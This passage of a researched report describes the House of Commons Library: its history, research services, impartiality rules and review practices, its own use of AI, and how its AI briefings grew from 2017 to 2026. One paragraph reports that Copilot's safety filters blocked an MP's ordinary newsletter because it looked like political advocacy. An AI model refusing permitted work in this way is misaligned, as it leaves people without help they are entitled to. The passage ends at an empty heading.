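# The House of Commons Library: its role, impartiality rules and coverage of artificial intelligence

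## What the Commons Library does and how its publications are produced

The House of Commons Library is the research and information service of the elected house of the UK Parliament. Its staff are officials of the House who work for members of Parliament (MPs) of all parties and for the people those MPs employ. The Library describes its job as helping MPs to scrutinise legislation, prepare for debates, develop policies and support their constituents. It still lends books and has quiet reading rooms. Its researchers also write private answers to individual MPs' questions and public briefings that anyone can read online for free.

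Most bills that become law come from the government, and ministers have the civil service to help them make the case, while a backbench or opposition MP has only a small office. An MP who had only the government's figures could not check its case independently. Penny Young, then the Librarian, explained in *How to use the Commons library* (2020) that an MP may have to master an unfamiliar subject in a hurry before a debate or a media interview. Asking ministers directly does not always help. Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026), a summary of a Commons committee hearing that April, records a complaint that vague government answers push MPs towards freedom of information requests and the Library.

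Outsiders often confuse the Library with Parliament's other research bodies. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) briefs both Houses on research evidence, typically in four-page notes, according to *Research briefings, Insights, Debate Packs and more*, a guide on w4mp, a website for people who work for MPs. The Lords Library is a separate service that supports the work of the House of Lords and its members, according to UK Parliament. Select committees are groups of MPs or peers that hold inquiries and publish reports, to which the government responds, as UK Parliament's list shows. Their work differs from that of the libraries. In May 2026, for example, a Lords committee made 17 recommendations in a report on drought, and the House of Lords Library then wrote a briefing about the report.

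The Commons Library publishes far more than any of Parliament's other research services. In early December 2026, the UK Parliament's *All publications* feed held 347 recent items, 274 of which also appeared in the Commons Library's feed.

### Origins

Accounts of the Library differ on when it began. The firmest date is 1 January 1818, when Benjamin Spiller took up his post as the first Librarian, according to the House of Commons Information Office's factsheet *The House of Commons Library* (2010). The Library also counts its history from his appointment. Young's article instead gives 1828, the year the Library moved into its first purpose-built rooms. The founding is hard to date because the Commons owned books and records long before it had an identifiable library, according to a review, published by the Parliament of Australia, of a history by the former Librarian David Menhennet.

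Spiller began with one room of 16 feet by 17. The architect Sir John Soane designed its 1828 replacement, which was gutted on 16 October 1834 in the fire that destroyed much of the Palace of Westminster. According to the Information Office, about 60% of the books were rescued but nearly all the manuscripts were lost. Eleanor Davis, a Library employee, writes in History Today that the fire destroyed two thirds of the collection. The figures may differ because one covers only books and the other the whole collection. The Library moved into new rooms on the river front in 1851–52, and MPs still use them.

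For most of the next hundred years the Library remained a place to look things up. George Benson, a backbencher in 1930, later recalled his dismay at a library that had "hardly progressed since 1850". In December 1944 the retiring Librarian, J. V. Kitto, made much the same complaint in a memorandum to the Speaker. *The House of Commons Library Enquiry*, an article of the time, reports that he described the Library as out of date and understaffed, with too little money for books and no serviceable catalogue.

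The 1945 election then brought in many new MPs who wanted more than the Library could give them. That October the House appointed a select committee of nine to investigate, as recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 15 October 1945 vol 414 c890* (1945). The committee wanted the Library to become "far more than a repository of books and parliamentary papers". Its research and statistical services both date from 1946. In BBC News' *The Commons library*, which marked the bicentenary, Young called this change from a reference library to a research library perhaps the most important moment in the Library's history.

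In 1967 the Library left the Speaker's Department and became a department of the House in its own right. Its researchers were then compiling boxed "reference sheets", which MPs could consult in the Library one at a time. Davis traces the move to briefings to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, when Parliament returned early from recess. John Poole, who ran the science and defence section, commissioned a connected account of how the crisis had arisen. The "background papers" that followed developed into today's research briefings.

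### Enquiries

An enquiry is a request for research from an MP or a member of the MP's staff. It might involve checking a fact, analysing a policy idea or looking into a constituent's problem. A specialist answers each enquiry individually and in confidence, and the Library does not publish the question or the answer on its website. w4mp's *Guides to Commons Library Services* advises enquirers to look first at what the Library has already published, then to tell the specialists exactly what they need and when, and to share any letters or documents that would help explain the case. In 2010 the Library aimed to meet the MP's deadline, or to answer within two weeks if the MP set none.

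The confidentiality matters because an MP may be testing an argument that even their own party has not yet heard. MPs can still use the results in public. Davis gives the example of Gordon Brown, who as an opposition MP used Library findings to argue that the cold weather payments system hit his Scottish constituents harder than people in the warmer south. Yvette Cooper's analysis of how government budgets affected women also drew on research she had commissioned from the Library.

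The best recent figures come from *The work of Research* (Dickson, 2025), a set of slides by Anna Dickson, the Library's Director of Research. They show that the Library has about 100 researchers in eight subject teams and answers over 20,000 enquiries a year. If the researchers handled all of these, each would answer about 200 a year, or nearly one every working day, on top of writing publications. The volume was similar in 2009/10, when the Information Office counted more than 23,000 requests, though its total included simple reference questions. The research service then had 47 subject specialists.

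Dickson's slides also report 3,715 enquiries in the first 100 days after the 2024 election, under the heading of increased demand. That is about 37 a day, below the yearly average of about 55. The period included Parliament's summer recess, so the figure would have to be compared with the same period after an earlier election to show a rise.

### Publications

The Library writes its publications for MPs, but anyone can read and reuse them under an open licence. Dickson puts the website's users at 8.5 million in 2024. There are 650 MPs, so even with all their staff included, nearly all of those users must have been people the Library does not formally work for.

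Its three main kinds of publication differ in purpose and length:

- A research briefing is an in-depth paper on a bill, a policy or a topical issue. Readers get a short summary on the web page and the full analysis as a PDF.
- An Insight is a quick-read article on a current issue, which the Library times to fit events. Young described the set that her staff wrote for the new Parliament in 2020 as ten-minute reads. The House of Commons Library has 80 web pages of Insights in its list.
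- A debate pack is a short briefing for one scheduled debate that is not about a bill. It gathers background, parliamentary and press material, and suggestions for further reading.

Most of the House of Commons Library's publications are research briefings. Its *Research Briefing* list had about 9,600 papers in autumn 2026 (643 pages of 15 entries), and its list of debate packs had about 2,400 in August 2026 (162 pages of 15).

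One page of the House of Commons Library's *Debate Pack* list contains 15 packs from 2 to 16 December 2025, on subjects including planning policy for quarries, community audiology, grassroots cricket clubs, self-determination in Kashmir, oil refining, Fairtrade certification, asylum reform, water scarcity and AI safety. The subjects vary this widely because the debates do. Most of the debates took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where a minister replies and MPs do not vote on the policy. PSA Parliaments, a group of academics who study legislatures, notes that MPs often use these debates for "hyperlocal" matters that would not normally get time in the main chamber.

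The debate pack is disappearing as a separate label. In June 2026 the first page of the list, with *Secondary breast cancer* at the top, went back to debates in early March, so the House of Commons Library had filed about as many packs in three months as it had in that one fortnight of December. The Library still briefs MPs for debates but labels more of the papers research briefings, including one in September 2026 for a Westminster Hall debate on compensation for Equitable Life policyholders. A count of debate packs alone will therefore miss most of the debate briefings from later in 2026.

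### From prompt to revision

Under its *Editorial policy*, the House of Commons Library aims to brief MPs on every major government bill, and on the leading private members' bills (those from MPs who are not ministers), in time for second reading, the first debate and vote on a bill's general principles. It also aims to produce shorter briefings for the most important debates that are not about legislation. What else it publishes depends on how much time its researchers have and on parliamentary business, questions from MPs and their staff, topical issues, policy developments, new data and international events.

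Several of these appear in the House of Commons Library's *Research Briefing* list for a single week of January 2026. *Insurance: FAQs* answers some of the questions that the Library most often gets about insurance, so in that case enquiries to the private service led to a public briefing. The list also includes a paper on the progress of the Holocaust Memorial Bill, a summary of suicide statistics, and a briefing dated 6 January on the US military operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. New data can prompt several papers at once. On 20 October 2026 the Library published six papers on jobs and pay. Three of them came out within two minutes, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons* feed, as one would expect on a day when new official figures are released.

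Whoever secures time for a debate prompts the Library's work on it. This may be an individual MP, the public, or the Backbench Business Committee, which chooses subjects on behalf of MPs outside the government. The House of Commons Library's *Debate Pack* list shows that staff prepared a pack in February 2026 because an e-petition with more than 120,000 signatures had secured a debate on letting voters declare no confidence in the government. Ministers also set some of the timetable, and another pack that month covered the yearly motion to approve police funding.

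Debate packs are due before the debate and can appear very shortly before it. Of the 15 packs from December 2025, 14 are dated before their debate. Six of those, including the one on AI safety, are dated the day before, and the longest gap is a week. Some MPs may have had the text a little sooner, because the date shown can be that of a later revision.

After an author has drafted a paper and colleagues have reviewed it, the Library publishes it online, often followed by others on the same subject. For the autumn Budget of 2026, it published a reading list on 8 October, a background briefing on 23 October, a summary on 27 October and a paper on reactions on 30 October. A briefing on the Finance Bill, which puts a Budget's tax measures into law, followed on 4 November. The Library may also publish several papers on a bill, following the second-reading paper with one on the bill's progress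 and another on amendments from the House of Lords.

The Library also keeps old papers in use by revising them, which makes its output hard to count. Dickson puts the output at about 50 new or updated publications a month. BBC News reported 900 a year in 2018, or 75 a month. Parliament's feed has 118 entries for November 2026, including a few duplicates. These totals probably do not cover the same things, since the feed includes constituency data pages and advice for MPs' caseworkers, and November came straight after a Budget. Dickson's figure still looks too low for 2026. The autumn 2026 list of research briefings has about 960 papers dated 12 January 2026 or later, which is close to 90 a month, even with each paper counted only once however often the Library revised it.

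Revising a briefing can also change its date, which under the editorial policy is the day of the last significant amendment. New information or updated source material can change the date, but fixing a typing error or a broken link does not. Readers therefore cannot tell from the date when a paper first appeared. *Constituency data: Population, by age* was dated 22 September 2026 in one list and 4 December in the feed. A briefing for a debate on smoking was published on 8 October 2026 but appears under 12 October in the Library's *Research Briefing* list. A December 2025 debate pack on independent lifeboats is dated six weeks after its debate, most likely because it was amended later.

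A briefing's serial number is a better guide to its age than its date. *AI regulation in the UK* is dated 14 October 2026 but numbered 10003, while papers new that week had numbers around 12230, so it must be much older than its date suggests. Because briefings can be revised and redated, a list in date order cannot show when the Library first took up a subject, and two people who cite the same briefing a year apart may have read different texts.

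## The impartiality rules and how they are applied

The same short editorial policy applies to every House of Commons Library briefing, whatever prompted it and however often it is revised. The Library promises to strive for accuracy and impartiality, and to draw on evidence, relevant sources and its researchers' subject knowledge. On politically controversial topics, its authors "often" include a variety of views to help MPs understand the range of opinion. The views included are not those of the authors or the Library.

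The word "often" gives authors some discretion. UK Parliament's *Research material*, a web page about research by parliamentary staff, has a stricter rule that any opinion is presented as part of a range of opinions. The Library's policy also has no test for what makes a topic controversial and no rule on how much space each view should get. The authors and the Director of Research decide what to include and omit, and the policy gives ministers and MPs no part in that decision.

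The House of Commons Library's *Parliamentary Research Handbook* (2017) gives much more detail. The Library led the project, with contributors from the Lords Library, POST and the Commons committee staff. They wrote it for researchers in other parliaments, so it is a guide to good practice at Westminster in 2017, not a current rulebook for the Library's own staff.

### What impartiality means in practice

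The handbook says that complete impartiality in the eyes of every reader is probably impossible. The techniques it recommends rest on four ideas of what a researcher should aim for: neutral wording, a fair selection of sources, balance between parties, and fidelity to the evidence.

Neutral wording is the easiest of these to teach. The team advised researchers not to call a proposal "unjustified" but to report that some evidence points to its failing. They also warned against colourful adjectives, and against phrases such as "the origin of the problem", because people often disagree about the origin. Careful wording does not remove the judgement, however. An MP who supports the proposal will dislike both versions, but can challenge the milder one only by questioning the evidence.

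Impartiality depends on which sources the author chose. The team wanted sources to be authoritative, objective, relevant, timely and accurate. They asked researchers to take particular care with anyone who has a vested interest, and to give some background on the organisations they cite so that MPs can judge those organisations' political standpoint. A source's value can also depend on how it is used. For example, a minister's comments are a primary source for the government's policy, but not for the opposition's. Figures need similar care, because starting or ending a comparison in a different year can give a very different impression, even when every number is correct.

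The handbook sets a minimum standard for balance between parties. A briefing should cover the views of the government and the leading opposition parties, and may add those of pressure groups, academics or businesses. In *Library and Research Services for Parliaments* (2022), an article for the international library federation IFLA, Sonia Bebbington and Edward Wood, who was then a director at the House of Commons, asked for an accurate account of the government's position and a fair selection of alternative opinion. Both versions require the government's view, which makes sense when the reader's job is to scrutinise the government. The author has more discretion over whether to include the views of smaller parties and outside groups.

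Being faithful to the evidence may require an author to reach a conclusion. The handbook team thought conclusions were important where strong evidence supports them, or where an outcome is very likely or very unlikely. They advised more caution on controversial issues. An author in doubt should set out the evidence and let MPs decide.

### When balance misleads

The handbook team acknowledged that giving voice to all opinions can conflict with being authoritative. In her slides of February 2025, Dickson used climate change as an example. Under the heading "Evidence based?", she put two items side by side: a statement that there is no evidence that man-made carbon dioxide is changing the climate, and an account of a report that found human influence "unequivocal". All governments had signed off the report, including those of Russia, the United States and Saudi Arabia. The slide has no written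 answer to the question.

If an author gave each of these positions a paragraph, a reader new to the subject would think the evidence was evenly divided, even if the wording was neutral, the sources clear and the space equal. This problem is called false balance. The author could avoid it by stating plainly that the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, but an MP who doubts the science might then complain that the Library had sided with their opponents, and might trust its work less on other subjects.

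The handbook's advice on conclusions does not fully settle how to cover climate change, because the evidence is strong but the subject is also politically controversial. Whether human activity warms the planet is a matter of fact, so an author can report the state of the evidence. How quickly Britain should cut its emissions, and who should pay, are partly questions of values, so the briefing should include the range of party views. The handbook team likewise told researchers to distinguish fact from opinion where possible. As the list of governments in Dickson's example suggests, an author can also convey the strength of the evidence without adding a personal verdict, by reporting when oil-producing states accept a finding that is awkward for them.

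Limited or mixed evidence is harder to handle, because the author has no "unequivocal" report to cite. Even reporting that no evidence exists can favour one side. The handbook team recommended telling MPs when a search finds no evidence, partly because this may show that a minister's claim or a proposed policy has little to support it.

Researchers may also be cautious for reasons of their own. *United Kingdom's Parliamentary Administration* (Meakin, Yong and Leston-Bandeira, 2023) notes that permanent officials have often been slow to act because they must stay impartial in an intensely political setting. This point was about management decisions, but a researcher deciding whether to call a minister's claim weak faces the same pressure.

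The standard of balance is looser for confidential enquiries. According to the House of Commons Library handbook, a researcher may give an MP only the arguments in favour of a policy if that is what the MP wants, though it may help to add the counter-arguments. The researcher should still attribute claims and include the MP's question in the answer, because the MP might release the answer to the media. Without the question, a one-sided answer could look like the Library's own opinion.

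### Review, corrections and complaints

The House of Commons Library says in a statement on its use of AI that its expert staff write and peer review all of its publications. The handbook describes four stages of checking: the author's own review, peer review, editing and proofreading. Peer reviewers look for inaccuracy and imbalance, and an author with strong views on a subject can ask them to check whether the paper treats each side fairly. The handbook team thought the stages work best when a different person does each one, but said that in research services one colleague often has to do most of them. "Peer reviewed" may therefore mean that a single colleague has read the paper. Time is often short, as with the debate packs dated the day before their debates, and the team told reviewers in such cases to concentrate on the summary, the balance and whether the paper makes sense.

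Answers to individual enquiries get even less checking. MPs need them quickly, so usually only the author reviews them, although the handbook team advised a second reader for sensitive or complex questions and for anyone new to a subject.

POST has the same AI statement as the House of Commons Library but makes more use of outsiders. It often interviews people in universities, industry, government and charities, and may invite experts to review a draft before publication. It keeps editorial control, and a briefing may not reflect the views of those who contributed. Outside experts can spot technical mistakes that a colleague would miss, but their political views and employers could bias their advice. The handbook team therefore suggested asking them about factual errors, missing viewpoints and the quality of sources, while leaving the final text to the author. Outside review suits POST, which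 does not normally update its papers. The Library would find it harder to arrange before every second reading and again each time it revised a paper.

The Library promises to consider factual errors carefully and correct them after publication. It makes no similar promise about disputes over emphasis, and warns that it cannot always discuss its research with members of the public who have opinions about it. It also does not promise to list the changes in a revised paper.

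A complaint that a paper left something out does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Mandate Now's *HoC Briefing Paper* criticises a Library paper on duties to report child protection concerns. The campaigners argue that it omitted evidence from other jurisdictions and so gave an "unintentionally misleading picture". This is only one side of the argument, but if they are right, the paper could mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. The policy leaves decisions about omissions to a paper's authors and the Director of Research.

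The House of Commons Library website has a page for feedback and complaints. POST, another research service, explains how it handles them in its *Feedback policy*. It replies within 10 working days and tells the complainant whether it has changed anything. If many people write about the same paper, it publishes a single response. The Head of POST carries out the final review, so no one outside POST rules on whether a briefing was impartial.

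The House of Commons also has a general complaints scheme for its services. Under its *CCC policy*, staff aim to answer a formal complaint within 15 working days, and a dissatisfied complainant can ask a director for one further review. The House publishes anonymised summaries every quarter. The scheme covers standards of service and staff conduct, and does not mention the content of research briefings.

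Staff also have to consider their own political interests, and the House of Commons Staff Handbook has a chapter on conduct and conflicts of interest. According to its privacy notice for staff, the House keeps a Register of Staff Interests that can include political declarations, second jobs, gifts and conflicts of interest. It discloses the registered interests only of senior staff, from a certain pay band upwards, so the public cannot look up a more junior researcher's political declarations.

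### Defining and measuring impartiality

Xinmei Sun, a doctoral researcher, is trying to test whether Library briefings are as impartial as they are supposed to be. *Measuring the impartiality of UK parliamentary research services using automatic annotation* (Sun, 2025) defines impartiality as presenting information without privileging a particular party or expressing personal opinions. The project applies this definition to immigration briefings published between 1999 and 2024.

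Sun looks for semantic frames, the familiar situations that words bring to mind. To take an invented example, calling people who cross the Channel "arrivals" evokes a journey, while writing of an "invasion" evokes an attack. Software marks the frames in each sentence, using categories from FrameNet, a database of English. Sun compares the results with a sample of sentences marked by hand, to see how reliable the software is and whether a small amount of human work can improve it. The next step is to count how often competing frames appear, how the briefings treat sources with different political affiliations, and how often their authors openly evaluate something.

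The 2025 conference abstract describes this method but reports no results, so it offers no evidence yet that the briefings are biased or fair. The method could reveal patterns across 25 years that no single reader would notice, but interpreting them will be harder. If briefings used the language of border control more often than the language of refuge, that might reflect an author's leanings or the bills that governments put before Parliament. Sun's definition also concerns parties and personal opinions and does not mention the strength of evidence, so a briefing that gave two parties equal treatment on the causes of climate change could meet it and still mislead.

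Sun addresses evidence more directly in a *Submission to the Modernisation Committee’s Inquiry*, dated 16 December 2024. The Modernisation Committee considers reforms to the Commons' procedures, standards and working practices, and had asked what it should look at first. The university's record of the same document, *Submission to the Modernisation Committee’s Inquiry* (2025), has a publication date of 13 February 2025.

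Sun asked the committee to make the impartiality of Parliament's research services a priority. Sun argues in the submission that these services often take impartiality for granted and have not clearly distinguished judgements based on evidence from advice that might compromise them. As a result, in Sun's view, researchers rely too much on competing quotations, and a briefing can describe a quarrel between parties instead of the issue. Sun cites earlier research in which MPs said they would like more appraisal from the research services.

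Quotations protect an author by showing exactly who said what. The handbook team recommended them for that reason, though they preferred short ones. But an MP cannot tell from two opposing quotations which speaker has the better evidence, and may not have time to find out. Sun's criticism is therefore fair, although the submission gives no figures for how often it applies.

Sun also proposed annual or other regular reviews of published briefings, by the research services or by outsiders. Sun cites reviews commissioned by the BBC, which led to the discovery that an attempt to change its impartiality practices had failed. Peer review can improve individual papers before publication, while a yearly review could show whether the Library consistently favours certain think tanks or quotes one party at greater length than another.

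### The Library's own use of AI

The Library's AI statement says that people "research, draft and review all of our work". AI tools may help them find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility. The authors and the editorial team decide what goes in, and the Library accepts full responsibility for everything it publishes. The statement is undated. Dickson's slides from February 2025 quote the editorial policy without it, but she labelled the passage an excerpt, so the Library may already have adopted the statement by then.

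Some of the permitted uses of AI can affect the judgements on which impartiality depends. Using it to find information affects which sources an author sees, and using it to refine a draft can change the emphasis. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) describes work in both areas. Sarah Davies, the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons and one of its senior officials, wrote the paper for a meeting of parliamentary officials in April 2026. She reports that the Library has written guidance for its researchers on matters such as prompts, the instructions users give to an AI system. It is also testing semantic search, which looks for meaning as well as matching words, and ways for AI to help produce papers "without introducing bias or errors".

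In one pilot, staff built an AI agent to search and analyse the internal files of the Library's department. They wanted to speed up the discovery and "synthesis" of research material. Davies calls the results promising and says there is a wish to put the agent into regular use. Synthesis goes further than finding documents because it involves deciding what they show together. If researchers came to rely on the agent for synthesis, the Library would need to explain more precisely what it means by people doing the research.

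Davies also describes a problem with Microsoft's Copilot, the assistant used in the pilot. Its safety filters can block requests that look like political advocacy or an attempt to influence an election, and they stopped one MP from writing a newsletter. She does not report any effect on the Library, but its researchers summarise parties' arguments every day, and a filter that blocked some of those arguments could distort a summary.

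In November 2025 an MP asked what parliamentary officials had used AI for over the previous 12 months. Nick Smith MP answered for the House of Commons Commission, which oversees the running of the House. According to UK Parliament, he said that every official has access to Copilot Chat, the basic version of Copilot, and that "no records are kept of how that tool is used", so outsiders cannot learn from usage records how much officials rely on it. Common uses included taking minutes, summarising information and analysing data. His answer covered all officials and did not discuss the Library separately.

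The House can be more exact about a tool with one fixed job than about a general assistant such as Copilot Chat. Smith (2026), in *Written Questions*, explained that a new feature helps the office that processes MPs' questions by listing earlier questions that are at least 80% similar, which staff then review. The answer of November 2025 does not contradict the Library's statement, since people can write and review every paper while using Copilot Chat for help. However, the answer means that the House has no log of Copilot Chat use that anyone could check the statement against. The Library also does not promise to say which papers AI tools helped with.

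Readers can follow a briefing's references, compare quotations with the originals, see whether the main parties appear and try a different starting year for a statistic. These checks could show a careful reader that an AI tool had invented a source or garbled a number. The reader would find it much harder to discover that a search tool had ranked a useful report too low for the author to notice, or that the author had relied on an AI summary that left out an important objection.

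## How coverage of AI grew from 2017 to 2026

The Commons Library has been writing about AI since at least 2017, when it published two pieces. It then seems to have published little on the subject until 2023, when it issued three papers between April and August. Since then it has added two or three AI titles a year.

### Automation and jobs in 2017

After the general election of June 2017, the Library wrote Key Issues 2017, a series of articles for the new Parliament. One article was about press reports that automation was putting jobs at risk. It used the term "robotics and autonomous systems" for machines and software that can perceive their surroundings, reason and adapt. It did not use the term "artificial intelligence", but its examples would suit an AI briefing today. Nissan was testing a driverless car in London, and Enfield Council was training a program called Amelia to answer simple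 customer queries.

The article's best-known figure comes from studies predicting that between 10% and 35% of existing UK jobs had a high chance of automation in the coming decades. The studies used different methods, and some looked more closely at the tasks within each job. Studies that assess occupations as a whole usually produce higher estimates, because most jobs include some tasks that machines do badly. The 35% was not a forecast of unemployment, because all the studies assessed whether automation was technically possible, not whether it would save an employer money, and none allowed for new jobs.

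The Library said the evidence was limited, and noted that earlier technologies had changed the kinds of jobs available without causing mass unemployment in the long term. It also cited the UK's low use of robots as a reason to doubt that they would soon replace many workers. In 2015 the UK had 33 robots for every 10,000 employees outside the car industry, compared with 93 in the United States and 170 in Germany.

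*Artificial intelligence and automation in the UK* (Points and Potton, 2017), which appears to be the Library's first long paper on AI, followed on 21 December. It covered much more than jobs. Its references include news reports about a computer beating a champion at the board game Go, research on racist and sexist bias in AI programs, and Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. They also include a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The Library was therefore already considering bias and the longer-term future of AI five years before ChatGPT was released.

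MPs took up AI before the Library did. In September 2016 they debated a motion on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label for the merging of physical, digital and biological technologies (Parallel Parliament, 2016). The Commons Science and Technology Committee ran an inquiry into robotics and AI from March 2016 to May 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*) and published its report in October 2016. Points and Potton's paper links to that report more than a dozen times and to a single POST note four times.

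The paper was also topical. It came out the week after the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee took evidence on 12 and 13 December 2017. It cites the government's new industrial strategy, that autumn's Budget and a government-commissioned review of how to expand the AI industry.

### Few papers from 2018 to 2022

Less than four weeks later, on 17 January 2018, the Liberal Democrat MP Jo Swinson opened a Westminster Hall debate on ethics and AI (Parallel Parliament, 2018). MPs could have used the new paper to prepare. The Library's list of debate packs includes none on AI dated between 16 and 31 January, but a pack for this debate could have an earlier date.

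In 2019 the Library covered facial recognition, a use of AI, in some detail, though the titles did not mention AI. It produced a debate pack dated 30 April, the day before a Westminster Hall debate opened by Darren Jones MP. On 10 July it published an Insight on police use of live facial recognition. A report from Essex University had just found it "highly possible" that a court would rule the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology unlawful. Both publications treated AI as a problem of policing and personal data, rather than of employment as the 2017 article had.

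There is little sign of new work by the Library over the next three years, although Parliament was still interested in AI. On 20 October 2021 Nick Fletcher MP opened a Westminster Hall debate on the future impact of AI on the economy and society, according to Street Guide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Library may have written a debate pack for it. But the first reference in POST (2021), which looked ahead at automation in the workplace, was still Points and Potton's 2017 paper. POST would probably have cited a newer general Library paper on AI and jobs if there had been one. This evidence is indirect and does not rule out shorter items or papers on narrower subjects.

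### Three papers in 2023

The House of Commons Library published its next AI title, a debate pack on the potential impact of AI on the labour market, on 25 April 2023. The pack covered much the same subject as the 2017 article. Mick Whitley MP opened the debate in Westminster Hall the following day.

The pack for the first general debate on AI in the main Commons chamber is dated 28 June, one day before the debate. According to the House of Commons Library list, the Backbench Business Committee chose the subject and Matt Warman MP, a former technology minister, opened it. Street Guide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records his surprise that the House had "not previously had a general debate" on what he called the issue of our age. His remark applied only to general debates, and MPs had already discussed AI in Westminster Hall at least three times.

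The law firm Wiggin (2023) dates the Library's research briefing on AI and employment law to 11 August. The Library had now produced two debate packs and a full briefing in less than four months, after publishing hardly anything on AI for several years.

The vocabulary had also changed. The 2017 article was about warehouse robots and software that searched legal documents. In July 2023, the House of Lords Library (2023) used definitions that the Commons Library had "recently" published. They covered large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) and gave ChatGPT as the example.

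### Briefings kept up to date from 2024 to 2026

After the July 2024 general election, the Library again wrote a series of short articles for the new Parliament, including Simon Brawley's "AI in society", published on 16 July. A research briefing, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 20 August. Its subtitle was "A reading list", but it also explained the technology, government policy and the main concerns about safety. In *AI*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker called the briefing timely because the European Union's AI Act was coming into force and the UK was expected to make its own rules.

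The subjects became more specific in 2025. The House of Commons Library's *Technology* list has a briefing on how government departments use AI (4 April), a debate pack on AI and intellectual property (22 April) and the pack on AI safety (9 December). A briefing on AI content labelling came out on 20 January 2026. The Library's *Jack Clift* page lists two other papers by the same author from that fortnight, on deposit return schemes for drinks containers and evacuation plans for disabled residents. At least some of the Library's work on AI therefore comes from researchers who also cover quite different subjects.

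Two general briefings, on AI regulation and AI safety, were on the first page of the Technology list in early December 2026. The Library redates papers when it revises them, so it is hard to tell when either first appeared.

*AI regulation in the UK* is probably the 2024 reading list under a new title. The version published on 31 March (Rough, 2026) has almost the same definition of AI as the reading list, and nearly the same wording on the UK's lack of a specific AI law. The reading list no longer appears under August 2024 in the Technology list, which is consistent with the Library having revised, renamed and redated it. The briefing's low serial number also fits this explanation. If it is right, the first version came out no later than 20 August 2024.

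The Library has revised the regulation briefing repeatedly. A version dated 14 October followed the one of 31 March 2026. On 2 December the briefing was at the top of the Library's Technology list, which runs from newest to oldest, above a pack for a debate that day. The Library had therefore probably revised it again in late November or early December.

In August 2024 the reading list had its own section on safety and ethics. By the end of March 2026 Rough was directing readers elsewhere for information on AI safety, most likely to the separate safety briefing. If so, the briefing first appeared between those two dates. However, Rough may have meant the debate pack of December 2025, and the briefing may have come later. In the list of 2 December the briefing is directly below a pack for a debate on 29 October, so the Library had probably last revised it in October 2026 or somewhat earlier.

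### Counting AI titles in the Technology list

The Technology list had 11 pages of up to 15 entries each on 2 December 2026. Four of those pages give a rough measure of how often AI came up. Some publications appear on them twice, as an Insight and as a research briefing, so the table also gives the number of separate publications.

| Period | Entries | Separate publications | AI titles | AI titles per year |
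|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2019 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2023 to August 2024 | 15 | 13 | 1 | 1.0 |
| September 2024 to March 2026 | 15 | 14 | 4 | 2.7 |
| March to December 2026 | 15 | 15 | 2 | 2.7 |

The yearly rate of titles is the same in the last two rows. The count drops from four to two because the earlier page covers almost 18 months and the later one fewer than nine.

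Redating also distorts the count. The AI regulation briefing is now at the top of the newest page, so it counts towards 2026 even if most of its text is older. The reading list would have been a second AI title on the page for 2023–24, but it is no longer there. Both changes remove AI papers from the older pages, which makes the growth look steeper than it was.

Duplicates affect the count differently, by taking up space that other publications could have filled. There are more of them in the early years. A third of the entries on the 2019 page are duplicates, including one of the Insight on facial recognition.

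Some AI papers were never in the Technology list. The Library filed the April 2023 pack on the labour market only under "Work and incomes". A search for AI in the titles misses the 2019 papers on facial recognition and a 2026 briefing on data centres, which house the computers that AI systems depend on.

The list also has few entries for the years between the table's first two rows. Only two pages, or 30 entries, cover the four years from August 2019 to September 2023, while the next 12 months fill a whole page. The Library may have written less about technology then, or it may since have revised and redated many of the papers. The four pages in the table skip the spring and summer of 2023, so the evidence for a jump that year comes from the dates of the three papers.

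Those dates do not suggest steady growth afterwards either. There were three AI titles in 2023, two in 2024 and three in 2025. The 2026 titles were the content labelling paper and the two general briefings, at least one of which probably began earlier. The Library now covers a wider range of AI subjects and keeps its general briefings up to date, work that a count of titles does not measure. But three titles are still a tiny share of the hundreds of research briefings that the Library publishes or updates in a year.

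### Why the increase came in 2023

Much of this work exists because MPs secured debates on AI. Four of the ten or so AI titles since 2023 are debate packs. MPs had also debated AI in 2018 and 2021, without any similar run of papers, but in 2023 they returned to it four times in just over nine weeks. After Whitley's debate in April, an MP introduced a bill on AI and workers' rights on 17 May (Hansard, 2023). *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (Street Guide, 2023) records another debate, on AI regulation, five days later. Warman's debate followed in June.

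The government gave MPs a policy to argue about in March 2023, when it published a white paper, a document setting out policy proposals, on how to regulate AI. In the April debate, one speaker complained that the white paper lagged behind the changes technology was making to work, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market Debate* (2023) shows. The government had already published a national AI strategy in 2021 and consulted on regulation in 2022, but neither seems to have led to a burst of Library papers. The Commons Science and Technology Committee had also opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, according to Allen & Overy's *UK AI regulation latest developments and future direction*.

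OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after that inquiry opened. The Library published its first AI pack of 2023 less than five months later. According to Mondaq's *House of Commons Library publishes paper on AI and employment law*, the Library's paper attributed the increased interest in AI to recent technical advances. In a June speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Warman told the House that the issue had moved on even since the white paper. The government was changing its approach at the same time. The House of Lords Library cited Guardian journalists who had noticed ministers talking less about the benefits of AI and more about its risks.

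ChatGPT best explains the timing, because debates, consultations and committee inquiries had all happened before it without a comparable run of papers. Its effect is hard to separate from the effect of government policy, since ministers were responding to the same technology. The committee's inquiry also shows that interest was already growing, so some of the 2023 papers might have appeared anyway.

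Public attention to AI did not always lead to new papers. The UK hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, but the House of Commons Library's *Technology* list has no AI title between the start of September 2023 and 16 July 2024. The Library's wider *Science, environment and technology* list has none among its 15 entries from December 2023 to February 2024. A briefing first published in those months could since have been revised and listed under a later date. That is less likely for debate packs, which the Library has little reason to revise after the debate, and the packs that remain from that period cover subjects such as rural broadband and online misinformation.

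The gap in the list ends with "AI in society", which the Library published 12 days after the 2024 election. The Library had also written the 2017 automation article for a new Parliament, before ChatGPT existed.

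## What the AI briefings say and how they are used

The Library's AI briefings mostly explain a technology, set out the law that already applies to it and report what the government and others want to change.

### Work, government and labelling

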